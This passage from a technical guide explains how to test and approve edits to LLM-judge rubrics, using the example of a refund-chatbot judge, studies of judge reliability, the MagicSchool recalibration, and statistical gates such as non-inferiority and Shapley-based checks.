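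Repeated runs of one judge can overlap even more, depending on the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At temperature 0, every judge that Biskupski and Kleber ran five times agreed with itself on at least 95.5% of cases, so extra runs could correct little. When Subasic and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa between identical runs fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The temperature therefore affects how much a three-run rule changes the verdicts, and a team that changes either the temperature or the rule should retest the other.

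In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the strict rule in the table's last row, under which a jury accepts a query only if every judge calls it correct. They tried every possible jury from a pool of six models on 492 database queries written by AI models, and could check each verdict by running the query on ten databases. Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best pairs and trios were only slightly better at telling the two apart. Two independent judges that each accept 60% of wrong queries would together accept only 36%, so the small gain suggests that the judges wrongly accepted many of the same queries. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries but also rejected more correct ones.

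Both the number of models on the jury and the choice of models mattered, and the best jury for one query-writing model was not always the best for another. Replacing one member can therefore change a jury's verdicts even if its size and voting rule stay the same.

An extra judge can also make the verdicts worse. Biskupski and Kleber had six models review and correct their own first verdicts, and accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt. The loss was slight for GPT-4o and larger for the smallest models.

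### Changing what the judge sees

A fault in the pipeline can change the verdicts more than any rewording. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, studied judges that look for mistakes in the recorded steps of AI agents. The code that prepared the records for the judge copied each agent's messages but left out its tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to operate other software. As a result, 53 of the 60 steps under review looked blank. Two separate checking programs missed the fault. The files also matched their hashes, but a matching hash, or digital fingerprint, confirms only that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash.

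The researchers then restored the missing calls and ran five judges on both versions. They counted a step as flagged only if the judge called it an error in both of two runs. For the results in the table, each judge saw the record up to the step in question.

| Judge | Wrong steps flagged, of 30 | Correct steps flagged, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 → 20 | 0 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 → 21 | 7 → 9 |
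| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 → 19 | 15 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 → 20 | 23 → 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 → 19 | 17 → 7 |

The same fault made one judge look lenient and another look harsh. When the agent's mistake was in a step that appeared blank, Opus replied that it could not decide, which counted as finding no error. Luna flagged most blank steps whether or not the agent had made a mistake. A team looking only at these scores might have rewritten the rubric or replaced the model, when the fix was to add the missing lines to the judge's input. The researchers chose this one pipeline, with 30 recorded runs, because they had already found the omission, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. The refund judge could easily have one. If the chatbot confirms a customer's identity through a tool call and the pipeline copies only messages, a good answer may fail check 3.

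In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) changed the judge's input by giving or withholding the source text on a benchmark of claims that should follow from it. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct claims passed and the share of flawed claims caught. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold, the lowest-scoring judge with the source beat the highest-scoring judge without it by 0.188.

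Giving a judge more material does not always improve its verdicts. On news summaries, a larger share of the judge's complaints were correct when it had the source article. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, probably because the judge treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors. For the refund judge, this suggests supplying the relevant policy clauses and testing carefully before adding a reference answer.

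### Edit length is a poor guide

These results give little support for letting short edits through without review. Changing "every reply must be Yes" to "at most one may be No" takes a few words, and it raised the correct-passed rate by 64 points. Rewriting the hand-written checklist as a paragraph changed the layout of the whole rubric and moved the rate by 2 points. A limit on the number of changed words would have approved the first edit and stopped the second.

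Software measures of how similar two prompts are in meaning also don't reliably predict how well their verdicts will agree. Subasic and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between the two, which was not statistically significant. All their prompts were close paraphrases, so they could not test whether larger differences in meaning matter more. Still, the result suggests that a high similarity score is not a reason to skip testing. A reviewer will learn more by asking whether the edit changes what an output must contain, how the replies combine into a verdict, or what material reaches the judge.

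## What must a test suite contain before it can approve a change?

A test suite can only detect harm on the kinds of cases it contains. In tests by Asgari and colleagues, one automated gate accepted a rewritten rubric because no verdict changed on 36 test reports, but the new rubric failed far more good reports outside that set. A team therefore has to decide which kinds of cases the suite needs before deciding how many.

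### The parts of a suite

| Part | Example for the refund judge | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | Answers sampled from last month's conversations | The new judge fails good everyday answers |
| Borderline cases | An answer that gives the 30-day refund period as "about a month" | The standard has moved slightly |
| Severe-case set | An answer that promises a refund the policy forbids | The new judge misses serious failures |
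| Bias probes | The same answer as plain sentences and as bullet points | The judge rewards presentation |
| Held-out portion | A random share of each kind above, hidden from whoever writes the edit | The edit works only on cases its author has seen |

Ordinary cases should come from real traffic, but real traffic contains few failures. If 2% of the chatbot's answers are flawed, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten flawed ones. MagicSchool stopped including sampled production cases in its benchmark because true failures were too rare to affect the results. A team usually has to collect or write flawed cases on purpose.

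Borderline cases are the most sensitive to small changes in the standard and the hardest to label. If two staff members disagree about whether "about a month" is acceptable, the team can't count either verdict as an error. The case is still useful, because if the verdict changes after an edit, the team knows the edit has made the judge stricter or more lenient.

People have to supply or confirm the labels. Asgari and colleagues tried to repair an overly strict rubric by having a model write test reports and label each with the verdict it should receive. The judge matched 71 or 72 of the 72 labels in every round, yet with that rubric it still passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model had written its "good" reports to its own standard, which included advice on fixing the problems. The task did not require that advice, so the tests had the same mistake as the rubric.

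A bias probe is a pair of cases that differ only in presentation, so both should get the same verdict. The shop could take an answer that promises a forbidden refund and add a copy with bold headings, or one padded with polite sentences. If a judge compares two answers, the team should also test them in the reverse order. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judge models and measured style biases from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favor of formatted text over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04. Three of the models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. Length probes should therefore check for a preference either way, especially when the judge's model changes. RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness* generates and runs configurable stress tests for judges, which could save a team from writing every probe by hand.

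### The MagicSchool recalibration

In September 2026, Rohlfs and colleagues described how MagicSchool used a severe-case set to approve changes to 21 working judges. The judges had been raising too many false alarms. Over six months they ran 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second LLM judge re-examined every failure and did not confirm 94% of them. Analysts were spending their time on flags that called for no change to the product.

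The team had three levers:

- **Repeated runs.** A judge fails an output only if every run fails it, with at most five runs. The system stops at the first pass, so most outputs need only about one call. It records split verdicts but keeps them out of the main queue. Five of the judges kept a single run.
- **The judge model.** The team chose a model for each judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structural and mathematical checks.
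- **Softer rubrics.** The team told 10 judges to pass anything that was a judgment call, and 6 to ignore a single local fault. It told 11 to assess the response as a whole instead of failing it on any one listed item.

The judge for sycophancy, or excessive praise, is an example of softening. One of its rules used to fail any response with three praise phrases in a short span, so it flagged warm feedback that also corrected the student's work. The new rule fails a response only if it has at least five praise phrases and the praise is obvious on a first reading and displaces educational content.

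The team measured each candidate configuration on two sets. One was a benchmark of 2,482 invented requests covering 12 products, with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The requests were edge cases, but most answers were meant to be acceptable, or at least not bad enough to fail. The benchmark had no labels. The team used it to measure how much each configuration flagged, and therefore how much work it would create for analysts.

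The other set contained 570 severe cases, between 12 and 79 for each judge. The team prompted language models to write most of the failing responses. Commercial models refused to write realistic examples for some safety topics, such as self-harm, so staff wrote those with help from another model. A person reviewed every case, and several LLM judges also had to agree that it was a failure. The team dropped borderline or disputed cases.

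The selection rule required the four critical judges (student safety, companionship, diversity and inclusion, and factual accuracy) to catch all of their severe cases. The other judges had to catch a share that staff considered adequate. Among candidates that met their requirement and had a coherent rubric, the team preferred the one with the fewest benchmark flags, then the cheapest, then the one with the smallest rubric change.

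The rule excluded some candidates. In one severe case, a student asks an academic question and adds, "I can't take this anymore, everything is falling apart," and the AI answers only the academic question. The team rejected one proposed student-safety rubric because it passed that response.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags confirmed as real failures | 24 | 43 |
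| Precision (share of flags confirmed) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Median share of the benchmark that a judge flagged | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| Severe cases caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

The reduction in flags is too large to be an accident, but the precision figures are less certain. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but fixed rules dismissed some of the 4,002 earlier ones. If those rules wrongly dismissed real failures, the old precision was higher than 0.6%. The team also chose configurations on the same benchmark it used to report results, so results on new cases would probably be somewhat worse.

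The design can't separate the effects of the three levers either, because the team combined them differently for each judge. In an early trial on three critical judges, increasing the number of runs from one to three without changing the rubric cut flags by about 40% on average. Based on the team's logs, rubric changes probably accounted for most of the remaining reduction.

A more serious gap is that neither set could measure how many moderate failures the new judges miss. Under the softened rubrics, judges should pass failures that are debatable or confined to one place, but the severe set contains only blatant failures and the benchmark has no labels. A labelled set of borderline cases would have measured those misses. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the judges against human labels, beyond checking the severe cases and the flags. Their approach is reasonable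 for an analysts' queue, where missing a mild fault does little harm, but they say that sending split verdicts to a lower-priority list would be wrong for a live filter.

### What a perfect score proves

All 21 judges caught every severe case in their test sets, but the smallest sets had only 12 such cases. If a judge's true catch rate is $p$ and the cases are independent draws from the failures the team cares about, the chance that it catches all $n$ cases is $p^n$. A judge that catches only 80% of severe failures would get a perfect score on 12 cases about 7% of the time, since $0.8^{12} \approx 0.07$.

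A confidence bound turns this around and gives the lowest catch rate that is still plausible after a perfect score. For a one-sided 95% bound, find the rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

To support a claim that the judge catches at least 95% of severe failures, the suite needs enough cases that $0.95^n \le 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives

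$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = \frac{-2.996}{-0.0513} = 58.4$$

and so 59 cases, all caught. If the judge misses one, the suite needs 93 cases to support the same claim.

Rohlfs and colleagues report two-sided bounds, which leave 2.5% of the probability at each end instead of 5% at one. These are slightly lower for the same number of cases:

| Severe cases, all caught | Two-sided 95% lower bound | One-sided 95% lower bound |
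|---|---|---|
| 12 | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| 59 | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| 79 | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| 299 | 98.8% | 99.0% |

A gate only has to rule out a catch rate that is too low, so a one-sided bound suits it. Proving a 99% catch rate takes five times as many cases as proving 95%, so few teams can prove a very high rate by testing alone.

Even these bounds are optimistic. Fifty-nine rewordings of one forbidden refund promise are closer to one case than to 59. Invented failures may also be easier to spot than real ones, and MagicSchool kept only unmistakable examples. The calculation also assumes that the team chose the judge before testing it, but MagicSchool rejected critical candidates that missed a severe case, so any it chose had to have a perfect score. If ten candidates each catch 80% of severe failures and their results are independent, there is about an even chance that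 at least one catches all 12 in a 12-case test.

Even a small severe set is worth having, because a single miss can be enough to reject an edit. If the refund judge passes an answer that plainly promises a forbidden refund, that miss justifies rejecting the edit without calculating a confidence interval.

### The prevalence trap

Teams collect flawed cases on purpose, so a suite often contains a much larger share of them than real traffic does. This distorts accuracy. If a share $f$ of the suite is flawed, then

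$$\text{accuracy} = (1-f) \times \text{correct passed} + f \times \text{flawed caught}$$

When $f$ is 0.9, accuracy gives flawed caught nine times the weight of correct passed. Asgari and colleagues tested a near-useless model-written rubric that scored 5.6% on correct passed and 98.6% on flawed caught. Its accuracy would be 0.1 × 5.6% + 0.9 × 98.6%, or 89%, at that weighting, compared with 52% on a balanced suite.

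The trap can also make a team choose the wrong rubric. On the same reports, the hand-written rubric passed 97.2% of the correct ones and caught 83.3% of the flawed ones. Its accuracy would be 85% on the suite in which 90% of the reports are flawed, so a gate that compared accuracies would replace this usable rubric with one that rejects nearly everything.

A suite made mostly of good outputs hides a judge's failure to catch bad ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study from the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 LLM judges recognized over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be about 89% accurate on a suite in which 90% of the outputs were good.

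Even a moderate imbalance between good and bad outputs in a test suite can hide a judge's errors on the smaller group. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a Google guide from Chrome for Developers, recommends 30 to 50 human-labelled cases, for example 10 that should pass and 20 that should fail, including subtle failures. It suggests a target of 85% agreement with the human labels. On those 30 cases, a judge could reach 87% by catching all 20 failures and passing only 6 of the 10 good outputs. The extra failures help improve the rubric, as the guide intends, but a test suite that approves changes should set separate minimums for the share of good outputs passed and the share of bad outputs caught.

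### Google's audit method

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a three-part method for auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. The method first checks internal stability by running the judge several times on the same output and measuring how much the scores vary. Large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. This test is cheap because it needs no human labels, but it can't establish that a judge is right, since a judge that fails every output is also perfectly stable.

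The next part compares the judge with human experts, using measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. Google's reason is the prevalence trap, where a lenient judge can look accurate if most test items are valid. Kappa exposes the problem, since the lenient judge with 89% accuracy would have a kappa of about 0.25 on the mostly good suite, and the strict rubric with the same accuracy would have a kappa of about 0.07 on the mostly flawed suite. But the team can't tell from a low kappa whether the judge is too strict or too lenient, so it still needs the two separate rates.

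Google recommends building the judge from separate evaluators, one for each criterion, so that polished formatting doesn't raise the score for factual accuracy. It also recommends running at least two different models on the same output and treating growing disagreement between them as a sign that quality may be deteriorating. This is a useful warning sign, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that quality is holding, since different models share many errors and two judges that become lenient together will still agree.

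Google's method is a sound way to check a single judge, but approving an edit also requires comparing the old judge with the new one.

### Comparing the old judge with the new one

Suppose the shop rewords check 2 and runs both judges on 200 answers that staff labelled good.

| | New judge passes | New judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge passes | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Old judge fails | 6 | 14 | 20 |
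| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The pass rate on good answers has fallen from 90% to 88%. *McNemar's test* uses only the 16 answers whose verdicts changed, because the 184 on which the judges agree can't be used to tell which is more lenient. Ten of the 16 went from pass to fail, and six went from fail to pass. If the edit had no real effect on the pass rate, each verdict would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with chance.

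Asgari and colleagues use an exact version of this test. In one run on RAGTruth, they compared a rubric of ten generic checks with a judge that gave only an overall verdict. The rubric failed 29 faithful responses that the other judge had passed, and passed none that the other judge had failed. The probability of a result this lopsided by chance is less than one in 100 million.

Before approving an edit, a team needs evidence that the new judge is not much worse than the old one. Finding no significant difference is not enough. Almost no difference is significant when there are few cases, so teams with the smallest suites would approve the most edits. Medical researchers use a *non-inferiority test* to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. They choose the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, before seeing any results. The new treatment passes only if the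 confidence interval excludes a loss that large.

For a judge, let $l$ be the number of good answers it newly fails, $g$ the number it newly passes and $n$ the total. The change in the pass rate and its approximate standard error are

$$d = \frac{g-l}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{(g+l) - (g-l)^2/n}}{n}$$

In the shop's case, $d$ is −2.0 percentage points and the standard error is also 2.0 points. The one-sided 95% lower limit is $-2.0 - 1.645 \times 2.0$, or about −5.3 points. If the shop will accept a loss of up to 5 points on good answers, the edit narrowly fails, because a loss of more than 5 points is still plausible.

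With 400 good answers and the same proportions, 20 newly fail and 12 newly pass. The estimated loss is still 2 points, but the standard error falls to 1.4 and the lower limit rises to −4.3, so the edit passes. The outcome changes only because the second suite is larger.

Running both judges on the same answers reduces the number of answers the test needs. If the shop had tested each judge on a separate set of 200 answers, the standard error would have been about 3.1 points. The shop would have needed roughly two and a half times as many answers per judge to match the paired test's precision.

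Flawed answers need their own test, with a margin that reflects the harm of missing one. A shop that tolerates a 5-point loss on good answers might allow only 2 points on flawed ones, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of staff time while a missed promise may cost a refund. Suppose that, out of 200 flawed answers, the reworded judge catches 6 that the old one missed and misses 2 that the old one caught. The estimated gain is 2 points and the lower limit is −0.3, which is well within the 2-point margin, so the edit passes. For the severe-case set, the simplest margin is zero, so any newly missed case blocks the edit.

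The formula gives a standard error of zero when no verdict changes, so it can't be used in that case, but the calculation for perfect scores still works. If none of 200 good answers newly fails, the new judge could plausibly fail up to about 1.5% of the good answers that the old one passed.

### How a suite wears out

These calculations assume that the suite wasn't used to write or choose the edit, which becomes less true as a team reuses it. Suppose a team writes 20 new wordings that are all as good as the old one. If each measured change has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the highest-scoring wording will look about 3.7 points better than the old one on average. Choosing the highest score selects for luck, so the apparent gain would vanish on new cases.

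A gate has the same problem even if nobody compares the candidates. A non-inferiority test with a 5% error rate passes one in 20 edits whose true loss is exactly at the margin. If 20 such edits are tested in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

Medical statisticians call the gradual decline that can follow "bio-creep". It occurs when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the previous one, so later drugs can end up clearly worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated the same process for automatic approval of changes to medical software. Bio-creep was frequent under the simpler approval policies, even though the study assumed that the patient population and data source stayed constant. The study also developed policies that control errors over the whole sequence of proposals,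 for example by limiting the expected number of bad approvals.

A team could do something similar by dividing its allowance for error among the proposals it expects. If it expects 20 and wants at most a 5% chance of any bad approval, it can test each at 0.25%. This stricter level requires more test answers. The edit that passed with 400 good answers would now fail, with a lower limit of about −6 points. Comparing each edit with the last version a person approved, as the FDA's rule for medical devices suggests, requires no extra answers.

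The held-out portion protects against choosing a prompt wording that scored well by luck. Chrome for Developers recommends a "final exam" of 20 labelled cases that the team hasn't used to adjust the judge. A sharp drop in agreement there means the team has fitted the prompt to the cases it could see. The guide also suggests *bootstrapping*, which means drawing random samples from the existing cases, with repeats, and checking how much the score varies. This can show that a good score depends on a few easy cases, but it can't replace the final exam, because every sample comes from cases the team has already seen.

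Twenty cases are enough to expose a badly overfitted judge, but not to measure a small decline. If a judge agrees with people on 17 of 20 cases, the 95% interval for its agreement rate runs from about 62% to 97%. A suite that approves edits without human review needs a held-out portion large enough for the non-inferiority test, which for the shop would mean several hundred labelled answers.

Held-out cases also lose their value as people learn from them. A gate that returns only "accept" or "refuse" reveals little about the cases with each proposal. But once the edit's author reads the failed cases and rewrites the prompt to fix them, those cases belong in the visible part of the suite, and staff have to label new held-out cases to replace them.

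## Can an automated gate safely accept a rewritten rubric?

A language model can review and rewrite a rubric in minutes, so teams are tempted to automate the whole step and use a gate to accept or reject the result. In the experiments so far, gates that used human labels blocked most harmful rewrites. Each gate also passed some harmful changes, usually where its labelled cases were too few or too familiar. There is much less evidence on whether gates accept real improvements.

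### What models do to the rubrics they review

In the most detailed test, Asgari and colleagues extended their set of cloud-security reports to 108, of which 36 were correct. Twelve of the flawed reports omitted a real weakness that the researchers had added to the judge's copy of the inventory. The models that reviewed the rubrics never saw the added weaknesses, so these 12 reports tested whether a rubric could catch an omission that its author had not anticipated.

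The researchers started from the hand-written rubric from their earlier comparison and a model-written rubric that had passed only 5.6% of correct reports. A model revised the model-written rubric once after seeing 36 reports with pass or fail labels and the judge's replies, and the revised version passed more than 80% of correct reports. The model had learned from the labels that advice on fixing problems was optional. It also added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory.

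Claude models then reviewed both rubrics for four rounds without seeing any labels. They were told to look for ambiguity, gaps and flaws that no check would catch, which is roughly what most teams would ask for.

| Reviewer | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unanticipated omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
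| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, keeping the number of checks fixed | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging checks | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became too strict. In one environment, a storage system with a publicly readable payroll folder, the final version required a report to recommend closing the folder, flag missing logs on a second account and mention minor gaps such as absent resource locks. Each of these checks failed all three correct reports.

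The label-taught rubric became too lenient about omissions because Opus deleted the open question in nearly every environment. In the storage environment, Opus wrote in its change note that the question was "vague" and that its example hinted at credential weaknesses that did not exist. But the line hidden from Opus described such a weakness, a set of account keys that nobody had changed in 400 days. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a closed list of expected items. Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into the question.

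Across all 12 revision chains, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to failing a correct report. These counts slightly overstate the harm done by the reviews, because new checks often caught the same reports as the deleted ones, and the reviewed versions of the label-taught rubric still caught all 60 flaws the researchers had originally planted. The reviews also had few wrongful failures to fix, since the two starting rubrics had failed only seven correct reports between them.

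The same thing happened with human labels. On RAGTruth, one round of revision with labels raised the share of faithful responses that the judge passed from 42.9% to 71.4%, and then one round of review without labels cut it to 46.4%. The revision with labels had added a tolerance for small errors in peripheral details. The reviewing model removed it on the grounds that a misquoted number is unfaithful even in a minor detail. Many editors would agree, but the annotators had applied a different standard.

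Restricting the model to deleting and merging checks was the safest option, but it still carried some risk. SummEdits is a public dataset of conversation summaries labelled by people as consistent or inconsistent. On this dataset, merging produced longer checks, and the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 70.6%. This is a net loss of four summaries, which could be due to chance.

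### Dividing credit and blame among checks

A gate can accept some of a reviewer's edits and refuse others if it has a measure of what each check contributes. Counting how many outputs each check fails is misleading because three checks that fail the same flawed answer would count as three catches instead of one. Asgari and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result among its contributors.

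Take one output, and let $F$ be the set of checks to which the judge replied No. If every reply must be Yes, any group of checks $S$ fails the output when it contains at least one member of $F$:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ and } F \text{ overlap} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Now start with an empty rubric, which passes everything, and add the checks one at a time in random order. A check's Shapley value is the average change it makes to $v$ when it arrives. A check with a Yes reply never changes the verdict, so its value is zero. The verdict flips from pass to fail when the first member of $F$ arrives, and later members change nothing. Each member is equally likely to come first, so

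$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{|F|} \text{ if } j \text{ is in } F, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The checks that fail an output split the credit or blame equally. Each check's share is *catch credit* if the output is flawed and *false-fail blame* if it is good. A check has a *unique catch* when it is the only one that fails a flawed output.

Suppose the refund judge checks whether an answer states the right refund period, makes no forbidden promise, gives a next step, and apologises. Staff have labelled three answers.

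| Chatbot's answer | Staff label | Checks with a No reply | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a forbidden refund | Flawed | Promise | 1 credit |
| Gives the wrong period, no next step, no apology | Flawed | Period, Next step, Apology | 1/3 credit |
| Correct and helpful, no apology | Good | Apology | 1 blame |

Adding up the shares gives each check's record:

| Check | Catch credit | False-fail blame | Unique catches |
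|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next step | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |

The credits add up to 2, the number of flawed answers caught, and the blame adds up to 1, the number of good answers failed. Deleting the apology check would let the good answer pass without missing any flawed ones, because two other checks still fail the second answer. Deleting the promise check would let the answer with the forbidden refund pass.

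The figures hold only for the current set of checks. The shop could safely delete any one of the three checks that fail the second answer, but if it deleted all three, that answer would pass. A gate can avoid this by recalculating the figures after each deletion, whereas Asgari and colleagues recalculated only between rounds of revision. Low credit can also mean that the labelled cases never tested the check. If the set did not include the second answer, the period check would have no credit, but the shop would still need it.

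The calculation requires no further calls to the judge, which has already replied to every check. It assumes that a reply does not depend on which other checks are in the list. Asgari and colleagues found that 2.1% to 3.5% of replies changed when the same check appeared in a longer or shorter list, about as many as when they reran the judge without changing the list.

### Four gates and what they missed

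Asgari and colleagues tested four gates on the ten chains in which the reviewing model could do more than delete or merge. They scored the results on eight environments, with 24 correct reports and 8 unanticipated omissions.

The *regression gate*, like an ordinary software test, runs the old and new rubrics on 36 labelled reports from the other four environments. It accepts the whole revision only if the numbers of correct reports passed and flawed reports caught each fall by less than two, and the new rubric still catches every unanticipated omission that the old one caught. In nine chains, the gate rejected every revision and kept the original rubric. In the tenth, it accepted a revision that changed no verdict on the 36 reports, but the share of correct reports passed in the other eight environments fell from 95.8% to 70.8%. Ding and colleagues, cited by Asgari and colleagues, found that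 rubric edits that passed standard validation shifted a judge's preferences in other domains by up to 27.9%.

The *provenance freeze* needs no labels when it runs, only a record of where each check came from. It prevents a model from deleting or rewriting any check that a person wrote or that came from human labels. It also runs each new check on unlabelled reports and blocks any that fails more than half of the reports in its environment, since such a check probably requires something the task does not. The freeze protected the open question in every label-taught chain, so the rubric kept catching all the unanticipated omissions. However, it allowed new checks that failed only a minority of reports, and in one chain these lowered the share of correct reports passed to 83.3%.

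The *Shapley gate* decides on each change separately. It first matches new checks to old ones by similarity of wording, to sort the changes into rewrites, additions and deletions. It then blocks:

- a deletion, if the check has a unique catch;
- an addition, if the check has any false-fail blame;
- a rewrite, if it fails another correct report or loses a unique catch.

This gate kept the hand-written rubric from becoming very strict, and 83.3% to 100% of correct reports passed. But it did not protect the open question, and the share of unanticipated omissions caught fell to between 25% and 50%. Each environment had only one report with such an omission, and the researchers hid the label of whichever report they were scoring so that the gate could not use the answer it was being tested on. That left no labelled example of a flaw that only the open question caught, so the gate allowed the question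 to be deleted. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw per environment.

The *combined gate* applies both the freeze and the Shapley rules. It caught every unanticipated omission in the label-taught chains and passed 91.7% to 95.8% of correct reports in the hand-written ones. Nine of the ten chains stayed within 5 points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had reworded the open question so heavily that the software treated it as a new check. The reworded question wrongly failed one correct report per environment, and the hidden labels kept the gate from detecting this. The share of correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

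Preserving nine of ten chains is less impressive than it sounds, because the regression gate also preserved nine and a gate that refused every rewrite would have preserved all ten. The chains mostly contained harmful revisions, so they could test whether a gate blocks damage but hardly whether it lets useful revisions through. With only ten chains, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 55% to nearly 100% even if the chains were independent, and they all used the same environments and one family of models.

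The eight chains on human-labelled data are more informative about the drawbacks. For the label-taught rubric after two rounds of free review, the table shows the share of good outputs passed, then the share of flawed outputs caught.

| | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 78.4% / 81.6% | 71.4% / 89.3% |
| No gate | 58.8% / 85.7% | 48.2% / 94.6% |
| Regression gate | 58.8% / 85.7% | 71.4% / 89.3% |
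| Provenance freeze | 62.7% / 85.7% | 53.6% / 94.6% |
| Shapley gate | 64.7% / 85.7% | 58.9% / 83.9% |
| Combined gate | 68.6% / 85.7% | 71.4% / 91.1% |

No gate prevented damage to the SummEdits rubric. The regression gate tested the rubric on the same 46 summaries used to write it, and the damage hardly showed on those. The freeze gave only partial protection because the changes based on the labels were mostly to clauses inside existing checks. A team should therefore keep the labels it uses for the gate separate from those it uses to write the rubric.

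The freeze can also block improvements. In a RAGTruth chain where the number of checks stayed fixed, the Shapley gate alone accepted rewrites that raised the pass rate for faithful responses from 71.4% to 85.7% and the detection rate for flawed ones from 89.3% to 92.9%. The combined gate had frozen all ten checks, so it kept the old rubric. In the storage environment, the freeze also doubled the length of the rubric, because the combined gate kept all six original checks and added six of the reviewer's.

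Asgari and colleagues used only one pass or fail label per output, which takes little work compared with labelling every check. But the Shapley gate needs labelled outputs from each environment it protects, while the regression gate used labels from only four of the 12 environments. For the refund judge, the Shapley gate would need labelled answers for each kind of question, such as late parcels, damaged goods and vouchers.

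### Agreement among judges is no substitute for labels

Since labels are the expensive part, a team might prefer to run several judges and treat their disagreements as signs of an unclear rubric. Han and Kim (2026) tested this approach in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They split each rubric into clauses and had five judges from three companies apply them to a development set. A model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of those in each part of the rubric. As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of clauses picked at random from the rest. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation. The full study used 129,770 judge requests.

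On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the rewrites made the judges agree more with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement that works for more than two judges, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting random clauses had almost no effect, so the judges' disagreement helped to find the unclear ones. But the judges' rank correlation with the experts changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the study's criteria. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the contested clauses than after rewriting random ones, although each difference could be due to chance.

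The result makes sense, because a model that clarifies an ambiguous clause has to choose one reading, and without labels it has no way to check which reading people intended. Suppose the refund judges disagree about whether "about a month" correctly states a 30-day refund period. A model could end the disagreement by requiring the exact number of days. But if staff are happy with "about a month", all the judges would now fail a good answer. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then settling them with human labels or the original annotation instructions.

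*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with rubrics that had not been rewritten. On subjective rubrics, 42 judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the level among people.

Deleting contested items may work better than rewriting them. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) describes a filter that removes rubric items on which judges disagree, again without human labels. On one benchmark, the filter raised agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. But the filtered rubric covers less, and part of the gain may come from dropping the questions that are hardest to judge, which could easily include an open question about missing information.

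### Counting new errors separately

A gate that checks only overall accuracy can accept an edit that fixes 40 verdicts and breaks 30. The gate in *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), designed for rubrics that grade students' work, counts corrections and new errors separately. It tests each edit on a fresh batch of human-scored answers. It accepts the edit only if the lower confidence bound on the share of targeted errors that were corrected is at least 80%, and the upper bound on the share of correct decisions that became wrong is at most 8%.

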